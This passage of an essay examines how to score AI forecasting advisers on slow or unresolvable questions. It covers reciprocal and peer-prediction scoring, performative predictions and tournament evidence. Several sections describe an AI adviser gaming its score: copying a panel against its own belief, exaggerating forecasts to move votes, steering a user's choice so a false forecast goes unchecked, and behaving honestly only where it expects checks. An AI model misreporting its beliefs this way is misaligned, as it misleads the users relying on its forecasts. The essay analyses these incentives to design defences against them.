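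The participants could not simply copy the superforecasters. For new cases in India, the median forecast was about 122,000 in the reciprocal group and 118,000 in the outcome group, while the superforecasters said 75,000. The organisers had also told the reciprocal group that being accurate was the best way to win. The experiment therefore shows that people forecast the event when they can't guess the panel's answer. An AI adviser wouldn't have the same difficulty guessing it if its developer could put the question to the panel's models.

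The other study, in August 2020, used reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody could settle. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many people in the US would die of COVID-19 if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or two combinations of policies. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent about 48,000 deaths in 2020. They expected the order alone to prevent 27,500 deaths that year and a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent none.

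The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low ranking of federal contact tracing, but gave weaker support for ranking the stay-at-home order above every other single policy.

Agreement between the teams is only weak evidence of accuracy. When they forecast 2021 deaths assuming no new policy, the median forecast was about 110,000 and the median 95th percentile was 300,000. The official count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September, but someone who forecast 110,000 would probably still have earned a good reciprocal score.

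Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven also said they had sometimes given forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Their reasons included expecting the other team to be biased and treating their own team's median as a guide to the other's, even if it was wrong.

### Other ways to score without an answer

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, people give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. They score higher for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel say that a licensing law would slow down AI research, but everyone predicted 20%. A "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and a "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. People who believe "yes" should take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, and so expect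 the group to underestimate how common it is.

The method assumes a large group whose members started with the same beliefs and have since learned different things. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that the method makes people more honest in online surveys. But if models can predict each other's answers exactly, every answer earns ln 1, or zero, and this part of the score gives them no reason to be honest.

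Truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score answers by their statistical relationship to other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports a test on three Llama models. The larger models earned higher scores across 85 subjects, and scores tended to be higher in subjects where the answers were more accurate. But the largest model was about fifty times the size of the smallest, so the test doesn't show whether the method can tell leading advisers apart.

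Surrogate scoring rules use an imperfect stand-in for the truth, such as an expert panel's verdict, and correct for its errors. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) proves that the corrected score equals the true one on average. If the stand-in is wrong with probability *e* in either direction, the corrected score is

((1 − *e*) × score if the stand-in is right − *e* × score if it is wrong) / (1 − 2*e*).

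Suppose *e* is 10% and an adviser forecasts 80%. The adviser's corrected Brier score is −0.035 if the stand-in is "yes" and 0.715 if it is "no". If the event happens, the stand-in is "yes" nine times in ten, so the corrected score averages 0.04, which equals the adviser's true Brier score. The same correction would work for fast questions whose recorded answers are wrong at a known rate.

On slow questions, however, the error rate is usually a guess. The correction also assumes that the stand-in's errors are unrelated to the adviser's. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a trial on forecasts of whether scientific findings would replicate, but notes that without the real answers, the trial gives little evidence of whether the method found the best experts.

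Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each new forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else earns money for moving the forecast towards the final one. If the final forecast is *r*, someone who moved it from *a* to *b* earns

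*r* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

Moving the forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.085 if the market ends at 25%, and loses 0.037 if it ends back at 10%. The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so their forecast is a better stand-in for the truth than a random peer's. This design helps an adviser with unusual information, because later forecasters can take its report into account.

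The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs, and have information that is independent of the others' given the outcome. Models that draw on the same web pages violate the last condition, so a long queue of them may add little to the first one's information.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on a simpler design in which traders bet on the market's own final price, because nothing outside the market anchors that price. Researchers once settled a replication market this way because the replications were late, and its forecasts were 75% accurate. But the traders had expected the replication results to settle their bets, so this doesn't show the design works.

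### Asking what experts will say later

Some slow questions are also vague, and forecasting organisations make them scorable by asking what experts will say in the future. LEAP asks what share of its experts will agree at the end of 2030 that a given weakness is a serious limitation of AI. The median expert forecast was 55% for metacognition (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it doesn't know) and 20% for long-term memory. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

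The institute's 2022 tournament relied on a single judge for a question about AGI. Forecasters estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Using one judge requires fewer resources than using a panel, but forecasters also have to guess what Bostrom will count as AGI and whether he will comment on it.

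People can easily mistake a forecast of opinion for a forecast of the event. For example, experts forecast what share of their panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best match for AI progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average forecast, 23%, as the probability that progress would best match that scenario.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Their forecast that the panel will choose "rapid" should then be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

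The institute corrected the wording but defended asking about the panel, because that answer can be scored. titotal replies that the answer doesn't reveal what a forecaster believes about AI. Someone who says 50% may trust the panel and be unsure about AI, or may think the panel will answer at random.

### When the panel makes the same mistake

Suppose an adviser puts the chance of an event at 10% but expects a panel of similar models to forecast 2%. Under reciprocal scoring, its expected penalty is zero if it reports 2% and (0.10 − 0.02)², or 0.0064, if it honestly reports 10%. If the score instead depends on the real outcome and 10% is the correct probability, reporting 2% worsens the expected Brier score by the same 0.0064 compared with reporting 10%.

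This can cause harm even when advisers are honest. If one believes 10% and another believes 2%, the second gets the better score and the user hires it.

The 2022 tournament had a similar case with human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while domain experts gave 8.6%. Before the question resolved, a panel of superforecasters would have rated the experts' forecast as less accurate. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, so the experts' forecast received the better Brier score, 0.84 against 0.95. This was only one question, and the two groups were about equally accurate over the 38 that have resolved.

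Shared training data makes the problem worse by making mistakes more alike. Suppose an adviser and 20 panel members are each typically off by 10 percentage points, and the mistakes of any two of them have correlation *r*. The panel's average is then typically off by 10√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/20) points, and the adviser typically differs from that average by 10√(1.05 × (1 − *r*)) points.

| Correlation between mistakes | Panel's typical error | Adviser's typical distance from the panel |
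| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.2 points | 10.2 points |
| 0.2 | 4.9 points | 9.2 points |
| 0.7 | 8.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 0.9 | 9.5 points | 3.2 points |

Reciprocal scoring measures only the last column. As the mistakes become more alike, the adviser's score improves while the panel becomes less accurate.

It is hard to tell which row describes real models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. For people, it cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. It concludes that asking all three models gives only slightly more information than asking one.

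That conclusion may be too strong, because a surprising outcome adds to every forecaster's error. Suppose each event has either an 80% or a 20% chance, and two forecasters each miss the true probability by 20 points, up or down at random and independently. Chance in the outcomes adds 0.16 to the variance of both forecasters' errors (forecast minus outcome), and their own mistakes add 0.04 to each. The correlation between their errors is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8, even though they share no mistakes.

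Multiple-choice tests with known answers avoid this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happens more often when the models come from the same developer, share a base architecture, or are more accurate. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which may explain part of the agreement among accurate models. If the pattern also holds for forecasting, the errors of models on a panel will become less independent as the models improve.

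Attempts to combine AI forecasts also suggest that models make similar mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that extra forecasts from the same or similar models add little. Grok 4 was unusually useful in combinations because its forecasts were less like those of other leading models.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes a program that learned how much weight to give each of 15 models. The weights correlated at 0.48 with how independent a model's errors were and hardly at all with its accuracy rank. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 or stronger would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

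### Making the panel a better judge

One remedy is to include people on the panel, but its effect depends on how the organiser combines the forecasts. If 20 models forecast 2% and ten people forecast 10%, the median of all 30 is still 2%. Averaging the two groups' medians gives 6%, which cuts the penalty for an honest forecast of 10% from 0.0064 to 0.0016.

People are slower and more expensive than models, and they may consult AI themselves. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when the assistant was instructed to be overconfident. But people who rely on the same models as the adviser are a less independent check on it. People can also make the same mistake as the models without consulting them. Top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress, so a mixed panel might have given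 a low score to an adviser that correctly expected more progress.

Organisers could also make the models on the panel less alike. The same survey reports that discussion improves accuracy between different models but not between copies of one model. Giving each model different evidence also reduces herding. This helps when the models lack information, but probably less when they all misread the same kind of evidence.

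Another remedy is to check the panel's forecasts against real outcomes. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call reciprocal scoring a "silver standard" that should be trusted only where it has been shown to work, for example by predicting real outcomes. They suggest asking forecasters to predict both the answer to a slow question and the other team's median forecast, so that organisers can score the prediction of the median now and the answer when the question resolves.

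Random checks can also restore some of the incentive to be honest. Suppose real outcomes decide the score on a tenth of the questions, and the adviser can't tell which ones. The report with the best expected score is then 2.8% instead of 2%. If each checked question counts nine times as much as an unchecked one, the best report rises to 6%.

An adviser can usually tell that a question about 2060 won't resolve this year, so it can answer questions about next quarter honestly and copy the panel on the rest. The checks would still show how biased the panel is on fast questions, but its bias may be different on slow ones.

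titotal's remedy for the LEAP survey, asking for the forecaster's own belief as well as for the panel's view, is cheap and would help here too. An adviser that reports 10% for the event and 2% for the panel has shown the user that it disagrees, and it can still earn full marks for predicting the panel. Nobody can score the 10% yet, but organisers can watch whether the panel moves towards it as evidence comes in.

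A panel's average forecast can change within months. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked the same people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. An adviser that had predicted these changes could have earned credit for them within nine months, even though the question is about 2040.

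An adviser that consistently predicted how the panel's views would change would be noticing something the panel had missed. That might be evidence about AI, or it might only be which opinions are becoming popular among experts. The score would be the same in either case.

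## What if a forecast changes the event it predicts?

If people act on an adviser's forecasts, the adviser can sometimes improve its score by announcing a probability it doesn't believe. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when the forecast has no effect on the event. Published forecasts seem to affect votes only a little, but an AI developer has a lot of control over some of the events its adviser forecasts.

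*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes a stable prediction, which is accurate once people have reacted to it, from an optimal one, which gets the best expected score after that reaction.

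### A bill that follows its forecast

Suppose legislators like to back bills that look likely to pass, and they all read the same adviser's forecasts. Suppose also that if the adviser announces probability *p* for an AI licensing bill, the bill's actual chance of passing becomes 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The announcement matches the chance it produces only if *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which means *p* = 0.5.

If the adviser forecasts a probability *p* and the actual chance is *f*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). The first term measures the adviser's error. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest when *f* is 50%.

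| Announced | Actual chance | Error term | Unpredictability term | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast of 50% has the worst expected score. Announcing 100% is 20 points too high, but it scores better because the announcement makes the vote easier to predict. Announcing 0% scores just as well, so the adviser is rewarded for avoiding a close vote, whether or not the bill passes.

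Under the log score, the adviser scores best by announcing about 84% or 16%. Announcing 84% makes the actual chance about 70%.

The adviser needs a lot of influence to improve its score this way. Announcing 100% has an expected Brier score equal to the chance that the bill fails, so it beats an honest 50%, which scores 0.25, only if it lifts the bill's chance of passing above 75%. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with weaker influence, in which a coin's bias depends slightly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the accurate forecast is 72.2%, but a forecast of 75% gets the best score, which is better by only 0.0006.

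An adviser could come to exaggerate without anyone intending it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen, including economic competition that favours the systems with the best scores. Training only on past questions doesn't directly reward a model for influencing outcomes, because those outcomes are already fixed, but Hudson warns that the model might still use its influence once it has some.

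An adviser that just keeps correcting its forecast would become honest in this example. If it first announces 90%, the bill's chance of passing is 74%. If it then announces 74%, the chance falls to about 64%, and further corrections bring both the forecast and the chance to 50%.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strictly proper scoring rule always rewards honesty when forecasts influence the events they predict. For every such rule, there are cases where only one forecast would be accurate once announced, but a different forecast scores better. Such cases are the norm under fairly mild assumptions about how people react.

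For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the forecast with the best expected score differs from the actual chance by at most half the strength of the forecast's influence on that chance. If each extra point in the forecast moves the actual chance by 0.2 points, the error can be up to 10 points. It reaches 10 points when the chance is 0.1 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is the forecast. The accurate forecast is then 12.5%, but the adviser gets the best expected score by announcing 0%, which makes the actual chance 10%.

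For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can make this error as small as the user likes. Under one such rule, the adviser would announce 52.5% for the licensing bill, which makes the chance 51.5%. But a small mistake near 60% would lower the adviser's score about 400 times as much as the same mistake near 50%, so the adviser would have little reason to be careful about close votes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule of this kind has the same drawback. With three or more possible outcomes, such as which of several companies will have the best model, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

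These results assume that the adviser optimizes only for its score and can partly predict how people will react. They don't show how often real AI systems behave this way.

Even an honest adviser may have several accurate forecasts to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. Readers' reactions would make a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% accurate. The treaty to slow down AI could work the same way. Suppose its chance is 1% if donors read a forecast of 1% and give up, and 10% if they read 10% and keep funding the campaign. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the expected Brier score is 0.0099 for the 1% forecast and 0.09 for the 10% forecast. An adviser seeking the best score would announce 1%, and its record would look perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises the same doubt about whether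 accurate predictions are valuable when the predictor has shaped the outcomes.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an adviser forecasts a 90% chance that hackers will steal a company's best model this year. The company tightens its security in response, and nobody steals the model. The adviser gets a poor Brier score of 0.81, although this may have been its most useful forecast.

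Sometimes no forecast can be right. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij imagine policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases is above 50% (*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, 2025). If distancing always works and cases always surge without it, any forecast above 50% leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many.

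Their remedy is to make a separate forecast for each possible response, such as the chance of theft with the new security and the chance without it. Publishing these forecasts doesn't make them wrong, provided they affect the chance of theft only through the company's decision. If hackers also read the forecasts and choose their targets accordingly, publishing them can again make them wrong.

Separate forecasts also give the adviser a way to steer the decision. Boeken and colleagues and Hudson both use an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a user can fund one of two campaigns for a bill and picks the one the adviser rates higher. Campaign A would give the bill a 50% chance of passing, and campaign B would give it 25%. If the adviser forecasts honestly, the user picks A and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it forecasts 20% for A and 25% for B, the user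 picks B and the adviser's expected score improves to 0.19. Because the user doesn't fund A, nobody finds out that the forecast for it was false.

Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't remove this incentive in general. One of their solutions is to estimate how much of the score comes from unpredictability and subtract it. For the licensing bill, that would leave only the error term, which is zero for the honest forecast and 0.04 for announcing 100%. But the estimate requires at least two comparable cases for each response, and many more to be precise, while most choices in AI strategy happen only once.

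### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to score each adviser by its lead over its rivals' average score. An adviser then gains nothing by steering the user to an easier question, because the question is easier for its rivals too. Suppose two advisers both say 20% for campaign A, and the user judges each campaign by the more favourable forecast. If one adviser switches to its honest forecast of 50%, the user picks A, and that adviser's expected lead over its rival is (0.5 − 0.2)², or 0.09.

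Hudson proved that under this arrangement the user always gets the best option and an honest forecast for it. The advisers gain nothing by lying about the other options, but they might not lose anything either. Hudson also proved that no other kind of scoring rule can achieve this without favouring some outcomes over others.

Competition can also fix the original problem with the licensing bill, if legislators respond to the average of two advisers' announcements. When one adviser says 100% and the other says 50%, the bill's chance is 65%, and their expected scores are 0.35 and 0.25, where lower is better. Announcing 50% is the best choice whatever the rival does. But if legislators listen only to the adviser that says 100%, the bill's chance is 80% and that adviser wins with an expected score of 0.20 against 0.25. A famous adviser could still gain by exaggerating when its rivals are obscure.

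Hudson tested the idea on small models in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models that could gain by influencing the choice became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the user's results stopped improving. Models trained to compete kept improving on both.

The proofs assume that all the advisers know the same true probabilities, which is unrealistic. Suppose two advisers both correctly give campaign A a 40% chance of passing a bill, but only one knows that campaign B's chance is 20%. The other thinks it is 36%. The user averages their forecasts and picks the campaign with the higher average. If the better-informed adviser says 10% for A, A's average falls to 25%, below B's 28%, and the user picks B. That adviser can then expect to beat its rival's score by 0.0256, but the bill's chance of passing is 20% instead of 40%. Hudson leaves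 differences in information to future work, although the experiments produced no such dishonesty when the competing forecasts differed at random.

### How far do published forecasts move votes?

The licensing bill's chance moved by 0.6 points for every point in the forecast. Real effects on voters seem to be much smaller.

Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, showed 234 Americans a figure for public support for each of three policies, chosen at random between 20% and 80%. People who saw 80% were about 8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the policy than people who saw 20%. Each extra point of reported support raised that likelihood by about 0.14 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.21. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade and too small to distinguish from chance for the other two policies. The survey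 measured support right after showing the figures, so the effect may not last.

In *Off the fence, onto the bandwagon*, a Dutch experiment with 23,421 people, poll results alone had no effect on how people intended to vote, but emphasising that a party was growing in the polls increased its support.

Forecasts can also affect whether people vote. In experiments reported in *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result and lowered turnout. Field evidence suggests that such effects are small. The essay *When Predictions Become News* describes a tied Massachusetts election that had to be run again. Researchers told some voters that the first vote in their district had come down to a single ballot, and turnout barely changed. In Swiss referendums, heavily publicised close polls seem to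 have raised turnout by a few percentage points. The essay's author receives consulting income from an investor in the prediction market Kalshi, but other researchers conducted the studies.

A small effect on voters can still have a large effect on the chance of winning. Suppose a referendum on AI would otherwise be even, and the result has a standard deviation of three points. If a forecast of 100% instead of 50% raises support by one point, the chance of passing rises from 50% to 63%. A rise of about two points would bring it to 75%, the level at which exaggerating starts to benefit the forecaster. Close votes are common. According to The Loop's *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?*, margins below 2.5 points have decided more than a quarter of parliamentary elections in the European Union since 2000.

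Votes on AI may be easier to influence than most. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that free trade showed the largest effect because it didn't divide people by party and many had no firm view on it. *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021) similarly argues that polls can easily influence primaries with many similar candidates but not contests between two parties. A new AI bill on which the parties have no clear position could be more like free trade or a primary.

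Most AI bills also depend more on legislators, lobbyists and donors than on the public. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that these groups respond to published odds much more than voters do. Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to roughly 50% within a day of his June 2024 debate. Donors and party officials could see those odds, but they had also seen the debate, and Nechepurenko doesn't claim the market caused their panic. Nobody seems to have measured how much published odds change a legislator's vote.

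A US appeals court also found too little concrete evidence to halt Kalshi's election contracts, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*. The federal regulator of prediction markets had warned that election odds could affect fundraising and turnout, but it dropped its appeal in May 2025.

These effects could grow. Lee and colleagues expected AI forecasts to become more influential as their accuracy approached that of superforecasters, which the best systems now roughly match. Millions of people may also get the same forecast from the same model. Prediction markets could also affect events, and a modest bet could change the published odds in a small market. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 87% of markets on US congressional races held less than $10,000.

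### Events that a developer controls

A developer can change its own release dates without persuading anyone else. In December 2025, several accounts on Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes 13 accounts that were opened within 40 hours of the unveiling of OpenAI's web browser and bet $309,486 on its launch date.

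These bets suggest that someone had inside knowledge. They don't suggest that anyone moved a launch to win, but people who know a release date may also be able to change it. A company is unlikely to delay a major product for months to improve its adviser's score, but moving a launch from 2 July to 29 June may barely affect its business. If the adviser had given an 80% chance of a release by 30 June, that move would improve its Brier score on the question from 0.64 to 0.04. Five such changes would improve its average over 200 questions by 0.015, more than the gap between many leading systems.

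Developers can also influence the outcomes of forecasting questions about benchmarks. If an adviser has forecast that a model will score above 85%, the adviser's developer can train the model on similar problems or pay for more computing power during the test. The score may be real, but the adviser would get credit for its developer's effort.

Company goals can work like forecasts. OpenAI has said it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Announcing the goal may make the company more likely to reach it, because the announcement helps it recruit, raise money and decide where to use its computing power. The announcement could also alarm regulators, who might slow the company down. OpenAI will probably also have a say in what counts as an automated researcher.

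A good forecaster should take OpenAI's goal into account, much as it would use a construction schedule to forecast when a bridge will open. But if an adviser built on an OpenAI model gives the goal a 70% chance and OpenAI meets it, outsiders can't tell how much of the good score came from foresight. Even if an independent judge decided whether the system qualifies, OpenAI would still influence whether it gets built.

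### Sealed forecasts and safer questions

An organiser can stop readers from reacting to a forecast by sealing it until the question resolves. The adviser can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast on the day it is made, which later proves that nobody has changed the forecast. But nobody can use the forecast while it is sealed.

A compromise is to seal half of the forecasts at random, score only those, and let users read the others. If the adviser can't tell which forecasts will be sealed, it scores best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues mention similar earlier proposals, in which an AI system predicts a world it can't influence.

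A forecast that is accurate while sealed can mislead people if it is published. Suppose the licensing bill has a 35% chance of passing if the adviser says nothing. The right sealed forecast is 35%, but publishing it would raise the chance to 41%. A better sealed record will make people trust the published forecasts more, and their reactions may move the actual chances further from those forecasts.

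Sealing is also hard to enforce for a popular model. Anyone, including its developer, can ask it the same question, so many people may know roughly what the sealed forecast is. Sealing works better for a specialised adviser with few users, provided the developer doesn't control the outcome.

Another option is to ask questions that nobody has time or reason to influence. Boeken and colleagues cite COVID-19 forecasters who predicted only a short time ahead so that new health measures would have little effect on the results. A similar question about AI is how a model that is already public will score on an independent test next week. But such questions are little help in judging an adviser's forecasts about policy. Forecasting a minor bill that nobody lobbies over doesn't test whether an adviser understands lobbying, which may decide whether a major bill passes.

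Organisers could also exclude questions about the adviser's own developer. This removes the clearest conflict of interest but also some of the most important questions, since a few companies build the leading models. It leaves fewer questions for comparing advisers, too. If 60 of a list's 200 questions are about OpenAI and 50 are about Anthropic, advisers from those two companies could be compared on only the other 90. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and independent questions, the smallest gap that the usual test would detect 80% of the time rises from about 0.020 to 0.030.

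Organisers could report these questions separately instead of discarding them. If an adviser beats its rivals on its own developer's releases but not on anyone else's, it probably has inside information or help from its developer. A user could still rely on it for release dates, but should give that part of the record little weight when asking for policy advice.

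## Does accuracy on short-run questions tell us whose long-run views to trust?

So far, accuracy on short-run questions has helped little in deciding whose long-run views to trust. In the largest test with people, those who forecast the next three years well were about as worried about AI in 2100 as those who forecast them badly. The test was too weak to rule out a modest link between accuracy and worry. But people with opposed long-run views also tend to make similar forecasts for next year, so we can't tell from next year's results which of them is right.

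*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, then giving more weight to the forecasters who do best. It says that extending this to long-range questions "remains an open problem".

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, some about the next few years and some about 2100. After four months of discussion, the two groups still disagreed widely about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

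By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that came true:

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
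| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. For example, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

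But individual participants didn't beat two simple forecasts, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both forecasts. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat "the trend continues".

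The individual scores are hard to interpret because a participant could do well just by expecting little to happen, which may be a bad way to forecast the rest of the century.

The institute also sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

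### How much the missing correlation proves

With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.15. Luck also affects accuracy scores, so the observed correlation tends to be weaker than the true one. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences in skill. If a score has reliability *R* and the true correlation is *r*, the observed correlation will on average be *r*√*R*.

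Nobody seems to have published the reliability of the tournament's scores. For 38 questions, 0.3 is a reasonable guess, since Aldous found that even 100 can be too few to show who is more accurate. With that reliability, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16 (0.3 × √0.3), and a study of 169 people would have only about a 57% chance of a statistically significant result. Even if the observed correlation were zero, the true one could be anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.27.

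More questions would make the correlation easier to detect. If 38 questions have a reliability of 0.3, about 207 similar ones would have a reliability of 0.7. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.25, and a study with the same number of people would detect it about 91% of the time. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Their results will also show whether the people who forecast most accurately over three years do as well over eight years.

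The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, which tends to shrink correlations. Similarly, height hardly predicts success among professional basketball players, although it matters a lot for getting into the league. So the result doesn't show that a user should take a terrible forecaster's views on 2100 as seriously as a good one's.

Short-run accuracy could be a useful guide to the long run even if it isn't correlated with worry. Suppose the true risk is close to the participants' average estimate, and the best short-run forecasters come closest to it. Fewer of them would then be much too worried or much too calm, but their average level of worry would be the same as everyone else's. One way to test for this is to check whether the most accurate quarter of participants agree with each other about the risk more than the least accurate quarter do.

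Few of the 38 questions were about AI. The four results in the table make up about a tenth of the total. The rest included some other measures of AI progress, but also hydrogen prices, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, so someone could understand AI very well and still get a mediocre score.

On the four AI results alone, the experts clearly did better. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 0.0020 for the experts and 0.000031 for the superforecasters. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four probably have a common cause, and if they count as one result, the ratio falls to between two and four to one.

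This is decent evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI progress better. It is much weaker evidence that their 3% estimate for the chance of extinction is right, because that also depends on whether very capable AI would turn against people and whether people could stop it, and a maths benchmark can't test either.

The tournament also measured how well people predicted each other's forecasts, which is the skill that reciprocal scoring rewards. Better predictors gave lower estimates of risk, so a user who ranked participants by this skill would have sided with the less worried. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. People with unusual views may be worse at guessing what the majority thinks, whether or not the majority is right.

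### Why opposed views can score the same

A second test is the AI Digest survey, whose questions were all about AI. Epoch AI divided the respondents by whether they expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. On the five benchmarks, those who expected this scored −0.014 on average and the others 0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

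The two groups' views weren't very far apart. Half of all respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% expected them by 2040, so about four-fifths of the later group expected them in the 2030s. Few people in the survey thought it would take until 2070, so it provides little evidence about whether they would have done worse.

Still, there is good reason to expect similar forecasting scores even from people who disagree more. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Erdil thinks high benchmark scores are weaker evidence that AI is close to replacing human workers, and they disagree mainly about this rather than about how fast the scores will rise. If both expect a benchmark score of 80% next year and that is the result, both earn the top forecasting score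 and neither has a reason to reconsider.

Karger and colleagues found something similar in the 2022 tournament, where the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Less charitably, they suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to get an embarrassing score. Developers who train an AI adviser only on questions that resolve within a year should worry about this too, since that training wouldn't correct its views about 2060.

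### How to value a question

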